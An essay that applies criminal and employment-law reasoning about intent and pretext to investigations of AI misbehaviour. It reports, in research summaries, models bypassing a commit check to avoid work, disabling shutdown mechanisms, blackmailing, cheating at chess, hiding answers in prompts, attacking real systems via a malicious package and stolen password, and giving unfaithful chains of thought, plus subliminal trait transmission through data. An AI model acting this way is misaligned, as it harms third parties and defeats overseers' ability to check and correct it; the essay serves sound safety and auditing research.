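*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, then give it an unrelated task, such as continuing the sequence "845, 778, 982". They train a "student" model on the resulting numbers, which never mention cats. When they then ask the student for its favorite animal, it sometimes names the cat. In one of Cloud and colleagues' experiments, which used owls instead, the share of answers naming the owl rose from 12% to over 60%. Students trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher did not show this change, so the numbers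 themselves must have carried the preference.

Harmful traits can pass from teacher to student in the same way. In another experiment, the teacher had learned to give malicious advice. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but the student still gave harmful answers to about 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for control students.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that it depends on shared starting weights. Suppose two models start with the same weights, and someone adjusts the first slightly to make it like owls. Cloud and colleagues proved that training the second to imitate the first for one small step, on any inputs, moves its weights toward the first model's, or at least not away from them. Number sequences can therefore transmit a preference for owls, even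 though a reader won't find a hidden message about owls in them, because the same weights affect both the numbers a model writes and the animals it prefers.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, and Schrodi and colleagues (2025) have since reproduced it in Google's Gemma 3 4B. Researchers now dispute how general it is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that needs less computing because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily check this explanation against the GPT results. Cloud and colleagues also produced a similar effect without LoRA in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. If LoRA does explain the results in language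 models, traits may pass less easily when developers train all of a model's weights. But the experiments would still show that data can transmit a trait without containing any sign of it.

This breaks a rule that works well in copyright. In *Arnstein*, Judge Frank wrote that if two works have no similarities, no amount of access can prove copying. The controlled experiment shows that a list of numbers caused a cheerful remark about cats, though the two have nothing in common. A court comparing them would find no copying, which suits copyright law because it protects what an author has expressed, and none of that has reappeared. An auditor who applied the same rule to training influence would miss the connection.

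The clean-room method has the same weakness when models replace engineers. Phoenix's second team could safely work from a description of IBM's program that contained none of its code. But a developer that trains a model on another model's outputs can delete every mention of an unwanted trait and still pass the trait on, at least when the two models share a base. Reading the training data more carefully won't help, so the auditor needs a record of which model generated the data, or a control run in which another copy of the student trains on numbers from a teacher without the trait.

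## Telling a mistake from a purpose

Even a complete log of an AI agent's actions may not show why it took them. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of incidents involving AI agents, rates the evidence for what an agent did separately from the evidence for why. For four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real systems, it rates confidence that the models performed the actions as high, but confidence in the explanation as only medium. Anthropic had changed its explanation within six weeks.

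Criminal courts divide the question in the same way. A prosecutor usually has to prove both what the defendant did and the defendant's state of mind. The same death can be murder, manslaughter or a blameless accident, depending on what the person who caused it wanted and knew.

### Four states of mind

In 1962 the American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the Model Penal Code as a template for state legislatures. The code replaced a jumble of older terms, such as "malice", with four states of mind. Suppose a landowner knocks down a shed and kills a man sleeping inside.

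- **Purpose:** the person's conscious object is to cause the result. The landowner knocks down the shed in order to kill the man.
- **Knowledge:** the person is practically certain that the act will cause the result. The landowner only wants to clear the land, but he has seen the man inside.
- **Recklessness:** the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The landowner knows that people often sleep in the shed, and doesn't look.
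- **Negligence:** the person is unaware of such a risk but should have been aware of it. The landowner never wonders whether anyone is inside, although there is a light in the window.

Recklessness and negligence both require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. Whether a risk is justifiable depends partly on the reason for taking it, so a surgeon may run a risk that a man clearing his land may not. To cover people who avoid finding out, the Code treats anyone who is aware of a high probability that a fact is true as knowing it, unless they actually believe it is false.

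People who test AI models have begun to make similar distinctions. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of models rewarded for misbehaving, includes instructions for a second model that grades transcripts. In the scenario, an AI system can use an override code that stops a rescue. The grader must decide whether the system knew this when it used the code or thought the code would help the rescuers. The instructions tell the grader to excuse choices made out of genuine uncertainty. A system that suspected the code might stop the rescue but used it without checking could therefore pass, although a criminal court might well call that reckless.

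### What jurors may infer from an act

David Sandstrom admitted killing a woman in Montana in 1976. The charge required that he had killed her purposely or knowingly, and his lawyer argued that he had not, because he had a personality disorder and had been drinking. The judge told the jurors that "the law presumes that a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts."

In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court held this instruction unconstitutional. A juror could have taken it as an order to find intent once the state had proved the killing, or as a rule that Sandstrom had to prove he lacked intent. Either reading would have let the state avoid proving every element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt. Jurors may still infer intent from an act, and often should, since someone who fires at a person's head from close range almost certainly means to kill. But they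 have to decide whether the inference holds for the particular defendant.

If a model deleted the code that monitors it, an auditor who ignored this rule would conclude that the model wanted to escape monitoring, because the loss of monitoring is an ordinary consequence of the deletion. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives a duller possibility, that the model was trying to make the system respond faster. The remedy depends on which is true. A simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them may be enough if the model was confused, but a model that meant to escape monitoring would work around the filter.

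*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes a related objection to judging models by results. After something goes wrong, almost any consequence can look "unintended", so "misalignment" comes to mean any failure and can't be tested as an explanation. In negligence cases, courts guard against the same hindsight by considering what a person could have known at the time.

### Hiding the evidence

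Jurors often infer a defendant's state of mind from what the defendant did afterwards. A person who hides a body or lies about where they were appears to know that they did something wrong.

The Supreme Court considered how much concealment proves in *Hickory v. United States* (1896). Sam Hickory had killed a deputy marshal and hidden the body, but claimed self-defense. The Court set aside his murder conviction because the trial judge had exaggerated the weight of the concealment as evidence. Innocent people sometimes hide evidence because they fear that nobody will believe them. Concealment is also weak evidence of which crime a person committed, since someone guilty of manslaughter has nearly as much reason to hide a body as a murderer does.

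Finding no concealment is weak evidence too. Some guilty people don't try to hide what they did, and others hide it so well that investigators find nothing.

### Repeated accidents

Bessie Mundy drowned in a bath in 1912, shortly after making a will in favor of George Joseph Smith, who had married her under a false name. At Smith's trial for her murder, prosecutors presented evidence that two other women had drowned in their baths soon after going through marriage ceremonies with him. He had stood to gain from their deaths as well. In *R v. Smith* (1915), the Court of Criminal Appeal in London held that the jury could hear this evidence. One drowning might be an accident, but three are very hard to explain that way. Lawyers call this reasoning the doctrine of chances.

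This inference depends on the accidents having no innocent cause in common. If all three women had died in the same bathroom, and its water heater leaked gas, the repeated deaths would be evidence that the heater was the cause.

Runs of an AI model usually have a common cause, because they share weights and often a prompt. In one of Anthropic's incidents, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company. Each run was looking for a fictional business and found a real one with a nearly identical name, so the four attacks are little better evidence of bad intent than one. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), in which researchers recreated incidents involving AI agents, found that whether an incident repeats depends mostly on the environment and task, and less on the model. The doctrine of chances counts against a model only if the harm recurs in settings that don't share a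 source of confusion.

### Investigating a known act

Model forensics is the investigation of why a model took a harmful or suspicious action. It starts from a known action, whereas an audit can search for a hidden objective without any such action to explain. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* classifies the action as misalignment if the model knowingly violated the user's intent, and as a mistake if the model caused harm without realizing it.

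The procedure in *Model Incrimination* has two steps. Investigators first read the chain of thought for ideas about what caused the act, without assuming the model's stated reasons are the real ones. They then test those ideas by changing the prompt or the environment. Sometimes they remove a suspected cause to see whether the behavior becomes rarer. They also predict what else should happen if an explanation is correct, then check whether it does.

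Their investigation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used both methods. The researchers gave the model the small job of adding an automatic check to a software library. The check would run before each commit, or saved change, and look for type errors, which are places where code uses the wrong kind of data. The model then had to add a marker file and commit it. But the library was already full of type errors, so the check blocked the commit. The model could fix them all, or violate the prompt by finding a way around the check. It got around the check in 13% of runs.

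The model often wrote things like "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work" in its chain of thought. It also wrote that its approach was more proper than the user's. This suggested that the model may have been avoiding effort, or that it may have misunderstood and thought it should leave the errors alone.

If the model was avoiding effort, it should have taken the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix. When the researchers reduced the number of errors, the rate of shortcuts fell smoothly. If the model had misunderstood, it should sometimes have said, when asked about the situation in the third person, that the errors ought to stay, but it never did. Together, these results are good evidence that the model took the shortcut to save work.

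The researchers tested separately whether the model knew that the user would disapprove. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would examine, where a narrow review would miss the workaround that a broad one would catch. A model with something to hide should choose the narrow review more often after a workaround than after honestly fixing the errors, but Kimi K2 Thinking didn't. The researchers concluded that the laziness was real but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, and warned that they could easily be wrong.

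They give several reasons for the warning. The model may have recognized that it was in a test. The choice of review may have confused it. Or it may have been willing to disobey the user but not to hide the disobedience, just as some people who break a rule will admit it when asked.

How much the negative result should count depends on how often the test detects models that know they are disobeying. Suppose there is a 50% chance beforehand that the model knew, and that models that didn't know always pass. If the test detects half of the models that knew, a pass lowers the probability from 50% to 33%. If it detects only 1 in 10, a pass lowers it to 47%. Nobody knows the detection rate for the review test, but investigators could estimate it by testing models they trained to disobey knowingly.

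A model's answer to the third-person question is evidence of what it can recognize, but not necessarily of what it recognized while acting. Aditya and Gerson reported a related gap in *Why did my model do that*, an earlier set of investigations, in which Kimi K2 Thinking read a file containing a secret number. When they continued the run and asked the model about its own act, it called the act legitimate 80% of the time, but it never did so when they asked about the same act in the third person. In the Code's terms, a third-person answer helps show what the model should have known.

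### Innocent explanations

The evidence for the ten benign explanations in *If we had a misalignment warning shot* is not equally good.

In one of the better cases, models solving math problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even though researchers had told them to allow it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda traced this apparent self-preservation to confusion about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When the researchers stated that the shutdown instruction took priority, the behavior disappeared. A model determined to keep running would have had the same reason to resist after the clarification.

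Hopman and colleagues' blackmail result is harder to interpret. Removing one instruction about the model's goals cut the blackmail rate from 86% to 18%, so that instruction largely explains the higher rate. Macar and colleagues also found that sentences about self-preservation in a model's reasoning had a negligible effect on how often it blackmailed. But the remaining 18% still needs an explanation, and a person who commits a crime at someone else's urging can still do so on purpose. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misaligned behavior in its original blackmail tests.

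The evidence seems weaker in a third case. Researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking to write a prompt that would make an older model better at math in general, and gave it practice problems to test the prompt on. It often put the answers to those problems into the prompt. It stopped when it had to write down after every turn whether it risked doing this. The researchers attributed the behavior to poor judgment. That may be right, but a student who knowingly cheated might also stop if he had to keep a record of it.

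### Causes that appear only in combination

Changing one thing at a time can also miss a cause. Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to a company's investors. A legal review in the company's files showed that its main client was a security agency in Myanmar that used the company's product to watch an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, the model disclosed its concerns in the email.

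The researchers removed possible reasons for this behavior one at a time. Taking out the ethically troubling material lowered the rate to 35%, and no other single change had more than about a third of that effect. The rate fell to about 3% only when they removed several reasons together. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself, but it did once they had removed several other reasons.

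The recipient also affected how often the model disclosed its concerns. With the same content, it did so in 88% of emails to the company's board, 29% of those to a reporter, 23% of those to a regulator and 11% of those to landlords. If the model were acting only on ethical grounds, it should have told the regulator more often. The ethical material was the largest single cause, but the recipient's financial stake in the company seems to have contributed too.

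*Replication of Agentic Security Events* counts part of an environment as a cause only if changing that part alone reduces the harm. This is a sensible guard against false accusations, but it would not have counted the choice of Myanmar as a cause. Criminal law faces a similar problem when two people independently shoot a man at the same moment and either wound would have killed him. Removing either shot alone would not have saved him, but courts still hold both shooters responsible.

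### Chimpanzees and scheming

Some researchers doubt that such experiments justify talking about what models intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

In one striking story from the ape research, a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan for the first time and signed "water bird". But nobody counted how often she made combinations that meant nothing. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realizing it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs repeatedly demanding an orange.

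Summerfield and colleagues make four criticisms of the research on scheming: it relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes results in language that assumes models have beliefs and desires. One famous anecdote is that GPT-4 tricked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep out bots. Retellings often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and used the website on the model's behalf.

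In another study, models cheated at chess by altering the board. OpenAI's o3 tried to do this in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as good evidence. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, on the theory that a model might be trying to confuse its opponent. This is close to the presumption in *Sandstrom*, because the researchers treated an unexpected move as evidence of a plan without ruling out that the model had simply played badly.

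They also suggest rewriting menacing scenarios with harmless content. Suppose researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert but also tell it that another is better. Nobody would be alarmed if it wavered between them. A model that wavers between finishing its task and shutting down may likewise be responding to contradictory instructions.

Summerfield and colleagues say they want better evidence because they take the risk of scheming seriously. The forensic investigations address part of their criticism, since each one tests rival explanations and reports rates. But most still study settings that researchers designed to produce bad behavior.

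### Twelve features of a situation

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), also at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to supply the missing controls. In *Propensity Inference*, they put 23 models in 11 environments where the models could act in ways people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the AI. They called this behavior "unsanctioned" because it may have causes other than the model having different values from people.

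They varied 12 features of the situation independently. Six were "strategic", meaning they affected whether the act would help the model achieve a goal. These included whether the model's goal conflicted with what people wanted, whether someone threatened to replace the model, and whether the act would work. The other six included instructions to avoid misaligned behavior, the date, and irrelevant filler text.

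From more than 600,000 samples, they estimated the effect of each feature using the formula

odds of an unsanctioned act = exp(*b* + *c*₁(*F*₁) + … + *c*₁₂(*F*₁₂)).

*F*₁ to *F*₁₂ are the features, *c*₁ to *c*₁₂ measure their effects, and *b* sets the starting rate for a model in an environment. Each feature multiplies the odds, so a feature that doubles the odds would raise the rate from 1% to about 2%, or from 33% to 50%.

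If a model resists shutdown 20% of the time, it may have a tendency to preserve itself, or the researchers may have found a prompt that could make it do anything. They can't tell which from that rate alone, but they could study how the rate changes. If the model does tend to preserve itself, it should resist less often when the threat to it is removed.

Even this comparison can mislead. The first environments produced almost no unsanctioned behavior, so the researchers had to revise them. Suppose they had kept adjusting a scenario containing a threat until a model misbehaved, and then removed the threat. The rate of misbehavior would probably have fallen even if the threat didn't matter, because they had selected a version that happened to produce misbehavior with the threat in place. To reduce this bias, they tested their revisions on randomly chosen combinations of features and models.

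Strategic and non-strategic features explained the behavior about equally well. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between its goal and people's wishes, telling it not to do things people would disapprove of, and telling it to act independently or to consult people. More capable models were not more responsive to strategic features overall. They tended to be more sensitive to conflicts between goals, but individual models varied a lot.

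These results support neither treating models as consistent schemers nor dismissing the worry that they scheme. The equal split depends on which features the researchers chose and how they classified them, which they call a judgment. For example, they count giving a model a goal as strategic, but a model that pursues a goal in its prompt may only be following instructions, as Summerfield and colleagues would point out. The formula also has no terms for combinations of features, so it could miss an effect like the move from Myanmar to Sweden.

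### Models that entered real systems

Anthropic's incidents are useful evidence because nobody designed them to make a model misbehave. All happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access.

In July 2026, Anthropic said Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that claim and said it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now found two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify its actions, and recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when this could cause harm.

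In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked a password that the model used to enter a security company's database. Early on, the model wrote that publishing such a package on the real PyPI would not be okay, but it then concluded that it was probably on a simulated internet.

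Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident separately to other copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Jurors in a negligence case have to imagine what a reasonable person would have noticed, but Anthropic could ask the same model, without its long history of working on the task.

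Anthropic then reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, after adding signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time, roughly as often as before. But when Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of those runs, it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

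The other models behaved differently. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether it was on the real internet and wrongly decided that it was on a replica. It later recognized a real company's name and stopped its attack. When Anthropic reran the model from that moment, it stopped in only 5.5% of runs, so the original decision is weak evidence of good judgment.

Claude Opus 4.7 never claimed to be in a simulation. It recognized that the company was real but treated it as part of the exercise. Whether it acted against the company depended mainly on whether it had permission. Adding an official record showing that the business was years old barely changed the rate of such actions, from about 69% to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted lowered the rate to about 23%, and most of the remaining actions were harmless reading of pages. A more forceful prohibition in the instructions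 stopped the actions.

| Model | What it said about its target | What stopped it in reruns | Closest state of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | An outright statement that the host was real | Recklessness |
| Internal research model | Part of a replica, until it recognized a company | An outright statement, placed in its reasoning, that the target was real | Recklessness or negligence |
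| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | An explicit prohibition | Negligence, possibly recklessness |

Anthropic has an interest in how people see these incidents, but its September findings are harsher on its models than its July account, which makes them more credible. Its statement that Claude never tried to conceal its actions is weaker evidence of what Claude knew, because a model that treats its environment as a simulation has little reason to hide anything. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, was still conducting its own investigation in November.

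### Is recklessness the better description?

Mythos 5's behavior is hard to classify as either misalignment or a mistake. The model didn't clearly know that it was attacking real systems, so its behavior doesn't fit the definition of misalignment in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*. But it wasn't simply unaware of the danger, since it acknowledged possible real-world effects in about 88% of its answers to follow-up questions soon after it committed to the plan.

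In one rerun, the model estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was going ahead, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2%. Under the Model Penal Code, taking even a risk that small can be reckless without a good reason. A small chance of attacking strangers is hard to justify when the only benefit is solving an exercise.

The Code's rule about avoiding knowledge doesn't clearly make the case more serious, because it requires awareness of a high probability that a fact is true and excuses someone who actually believes the opposite. The result with the outright statement is also evidence against knowledge, since the model gave up its original route once it could no longer treat the target as simulated.

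Investigators can also test for recklessness by seeing how a model responds as evidence of harm gets stronger. A model that has made an honest mistake should change course when it sees reasonably good evidence of the mistake. One that knows it is causing harm, and is willing to, should continue even when the facts are undeniable. A reckless model should admit the risk as the evidence improves, but stop only when the evidence leaves no doubt. Mythos 5 came closest to the reckless pattern.

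*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) gives a more ordinary example. While working on code for one user, DeepSeek V4 Pro considered submitting the change through a colleague's account. It wrote that "switching accounts might be risky", then did it anyway. A grader would struggle to classify this if its only options were deliberate wrongdoing and innocent confusion. By contrast, the agents in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* did not recognize the hazards they caused, although in 64 of 164 harmful sessions they had already read output that showed the hazard. Those sessions look more like negligence, and the study recommends putting the warning at the point of action.

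These categories are hard to apply to Opus 4.7. Anthropic calls its behavior reckless, but someone who never thinks about a risk is negligent under the Code, and only 1.5% of reruns included any question about who owned the site or whether the model had permission. Yet when Anthropic asked the model what the system was, it gave an average probability of 25% that the system belonged to a real company with no connection to the exercise. A person who gave that answer immediately would probably have had the doubt already, but the model may have formed it only because it was asked.

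### Motives that may not be stable

The deeper objection is that models may have no stable motives for an investigation to find. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly. We can learn little from the performance about what the actor wants or how he will behave in a different play. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* raises the similar possibility that one part of a model could drive an action while another part represents it as wrong. It responds by defining a motive as a simple factor that helps explain behavior across many situations, whether or not it resembles a human desire.

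Mythos 5's answers give the objection some support. The model admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary follow-up questions, but in 27% when told the answer was a private note. Late in the session, its admissions rose from near zero to about 40% just after the software condensed the earlier record to save space. A person who changed their mind that much would normally have learned something new.

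The effect of instructions also faded quickly. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three turns of its own work came afterwards. Anthropic suspects that the model keeps going largely because it has already been doing so. That would explain much of the behavior even if the model had no settled indifference to harm.

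This is a serious problem for predicting what a model will do next, but less of one for classifying what it did. Criminal liability generally depends on a person's state of mind at the time of the act, and that state doesn't have to last, so a normally careful driver can be reckless for ten seconds. An investigator can likewise show that a model acknowledged a risk and went ahead anyway, without claiming that the model is generally reckless.

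To make the general claim, someone has to test the model in other situations, but the model may recognize that those tests are simulations. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only when they said, correctly, that the environment was fake. UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which examined a separate incident, warns that when a model correctly identifies a simulation and then misbehaves, it is harder to tell whether it would do the same in real use. The newer models might behave well on the real internet, or they might mistake it for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did.

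## Stated reasons, false reasons and confessions

Anthropic withdrew its first account of why Claude attacked real systems partly because the account had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. A court hearing a discrimination claim must similarly decide how far to believe an employer's explanation. Only the person who made the decision knows the real reason, if anyone does, and that person may prefer to give a more respectable one.

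### Three steps for testing a reason

Percy Green, a black mechanic and civil rights activist, worked for the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas in St. Louis until the company laid him off in 1964. He believed the layoff and the company's hiring were racist. In protest, he and other drivers stopped their cars on the main roads to the plant at rush hour, and he pleaded guilty to obstructing traffic. In 1965 the company advertised for mechanics and Green applied. It turned him down, citing that protest and a later one.

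In *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), the Supreme Court set out an order of proof for such cases:

1. The applicant shows that he belongs to a racial minority, that he applied for an open job and was qualified for it, and that the employer rejected him and kept looking for people with his qualifications.
2. The employer gives a legitimate reason for the rejection.
3. The applicant gets a chance to show that this reason is a pretext, a false reason that hides the real one.

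The first step proves little, but it eliminates two common innocent explanations: that the applicant was unqualified and that there was no vacancy. The second step is easy for the employer, who must produce evidence of a reason but needn't convince the court that it was the real one. The step is still useful because it gives the applicant a specific explanation to test.

McDonnell Douglas had a good reason available, since the law doesn't require a company to rehire someone who blocked its roads. But it could rely on that reason only if it would have treated a white protester the same way. The Court sent the case back so that Green could try to prove that the company would not have, and he lost.

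### When the reason is false

Melvin Hicks, a black shift commander at a Missouri halfway house, had a satisfactory record until new supervisors arrived in 1984. Within months they had suspended, demoted and dismissed him. The trial judge didn't believe the reasons they gave. Hicks was the only supervisor they had punished for violations by subordinates, and they had overlooked worse conduct by his colleagues. His immediate boss had also provoked the quarrel that led to the dismissal. But the judge ruled against Hicks, because Hicks had proved that there was a campaign to get rid of him but not that the motive was racial, and it might have been personal.

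In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that a court rejecting an employer's stated reason doesn't have to find discrimination. The dissenters objected that employees would have to disprove every innocent reason a judge might find in the evidence, including reasons the employer never gave.

Seven years later the Court considered how much a false reason can prove. Roger Reeves, aged 57, had worked for 40 years at a company that made toilet seats. The company said it fired him for keeping inaccurate attendance records. Reeves produced evidence that his records were accurate and that the director who pushed for his dismissal had made insulting remarks about his age. The company replaced him with three people in their thirties, one after another. A jury found for Reeves, but an appeals court overturned the verdict.

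In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products, Inc.* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Reeves, holding that the basic case from the first step, together with proof that the employer's stated reason is false, can be enough for a jury to find discrimination. The employer is in the best position to know its real reason, so if the one it gives is false, discrimination may be the most likely remaining explanation. The Court added that this evidence won't always be enough.

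*Hicks* and *Reeves* are consistent if a false reason is one piece of circumstantial evidence, whose strength depends on how often employers who don't discriminate also give false reasons. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of discrimination after the first step is 30%, and that 80% of employers who discriminate give a false reason. If only 20% of other employers do so, the likelihood ratio is 4, and proof that the reason is false raises the chance of discrimination to 63%. If 50% do, perhaps to spare someone's feelings or to hide a grudge, the chance rises only to 41%. Because the strength of the evidence varies in this way, the Court could not give one answer for every case.

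### People alike in all but one respect

In Green's case, the Court thought it would be especially relevant if white employees had done something of "comparable seriousness" and kept their jobs. Lawyers call such employees comparators. A perfect comparator is like the plaintiff in every relevant way except the suspected ground, such as race. If the employer treated the two differently, the reason it gave can't be the whole explanation.

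Perfect comparators hardly exist. A black mechanic who blocked the roads to an aircraft plant and then asked for his job back could probably not find a white mechanic who had done the same. Two employees seldom have the same job, boss, record and offence, so an employer can usually point to some difference between them. If a court insists on a very close match, most plaintiffs will have no comparator, but if it accepts a loose one, the different treatment may have an innocent cause.

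Law360's *Justices Turn Away Mexican American Teacher's Bias Suit* describes a claim that failed because the teacher had not shown that teachers of other races were treated better. The Supreme Court declined to review his case. Such a failure is weak evidence that an employer was fair, because there may have been no employee similar enough to compare with the person suing.

Researchers can create comparators by inventing people. In a well-known experiment from 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 fictitious résumés that had randomly assigned names. Résumés with names such as Emily and Greg got about 50% more calls from employers than those with names such as Lakisha and Jamal. This is strong evidence of discrimination across the job market, but it doesn't show why a particular employer rejected a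 particular person. The researchers would have had to give the same employer the same decision many times to show that.

### Criticism of the three steps

Some judges think courts would do better without the three steps. In *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Servs.* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a rule that required extra evidence from plaintiffs from majority groups. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, criticized the whole *McDonnell Douglas* framework in a separate opinion. He pointed out that it has no basis in the text of the statute and that judges have found it confusing for 50 years. It also requires judges to sort evidence into direct and circumstantial, although the law gives both kinds the same weight.

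Thomas's most useful criticism for auditors concerns mixed motives. Under the statute, an employee can win by proving that race was one of several motivating factors, but the third step requires proof that the employer's stated reason was not its true reason. Green's employer may have disliked both his protest and his race, which would make its stated reason true but incomplete.

The framework remains in use. The Court declined to hear a direct challenge to it in late 2025, over Thomas's dissent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026). The Court has since declined to hear another, Law360's *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit* reported.

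### Building the missing comparator

An auditor can build a comparator for a model's decision by changing one feature of the prompt and running the model again. Suppose a company uses a model to screen job applications. The model rejects an applicant named Jamal and gives a two-year gap in his employment as the reason. The auditor can change his name to Greg, fill in the gap, or do both, and run each version several hundred times. The table shows three patterns the auditor might find, with invented rejection rates.

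| What matters to the model | Jamal, gap | Jamal, no gap | Greg, gap | Greg, no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gap | 70% | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| The name | 70% | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| The gap, but only for Jamal | 70% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The model's explanation is right in the first pattern and wrong in the second, where filling in the gap makes no difference. In the third, the gap counts against Jamal but not against Greg, whose application has the same gap. An auditor who changed only the gap would confirm the stated reason and miss the discrimination. The Supreme Court anticipated this in Green's case, where it told the trial judge to look for a reason that was either a pretext or "discriminatory in its application".

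Auditors can also use the rates to assess single decisions. In the last two patterns, the model rejects Jamal in 70 of 100 runs, but would reject him in only 30 if his name were Greg. So the name made the difference in at least 40 of the 70 rejections (57%), which is enough for "more likely than not".

This comparator is much better than any Green could have found, but a name can suggest age, class or nationality as well as race, so the auditor should try many names. A model may also recognize an artificial-looking application as a test. And if the model is reacting to Jamal's postcode, changing his name will not reveal that.

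### Does the chain of thought disclose the cause?

Researchers have used the same kind of comparison to check models' chains of thought. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer more often than it would by chance, the hint must have caused many of the switches. The researchers then look for mentions of the hint in the reasoning.

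In 2023 Turpin and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they showed the models several example questions whose correct answer was always option A, then asked a new question. In another, the user suggested an answer. The biases reduced the models' accuracy by up to 36% across 13 reasoning tasks. But the models explained their wrong answers with plausible arguments about the question. Of 426 such explanations the researchers checked, only one mentioned the bias.

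In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models that, unlike those early ones, had been trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to follow the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

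*Why Models Know But Don't Say* found that only 11.8% of hints went unacknowledged, but this doesn't show that disclosure has improved, because the study tested different models and counted mentions in the final answer as well as in the reasoning. A user who sees only the answer, like an employee who has the dismissal letter but not the internal memos, also gets little help from a mention in the reasoning.

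These rates determine how much an auditor can infer when a chain of thought doesn't mention a suspected influence. Suppose there is an even chance that a hint affected the answer, and that the model never mentions hints that had no effect. If the model mentions 25% of the hints that do affect its answers, then the lack of a mention lowers the chance only from 50% to 43%. If it mentions 88% of them, the chance falls to about 11%. The rate for one kind of hint may not apply to another, so an auditor would need to measure it for influences like the one in question.

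One argument for trusting chains of thought, made by Emmons and colleagues in 2025, is that the hint studies are a hard case. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it may be unable to do a long calculation or carry out a complicated plan without writing out the steps. This is a reason to expect more disclosure when the hidden cause is complex. But in November, Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues showed in *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026) that a model's visible reasoning can justify an answer that a hidden rule has decided. The argument therefore depends on how much a given model can work out without writing, which may change with training.

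### A false account without a lie

In *Reeves*, the Supreme Court reasoned that jurors may treat an employer's false explanation as a sign that the employer is covering something up. This inference works because people who give false reasons for their own deliberate decisions often know the reasons are false. A model's account can be wrong without the model knowing it. The model has learned from human writing what a good explanation looks like, and it can produce one whether or not it has any information about what caused its answer.

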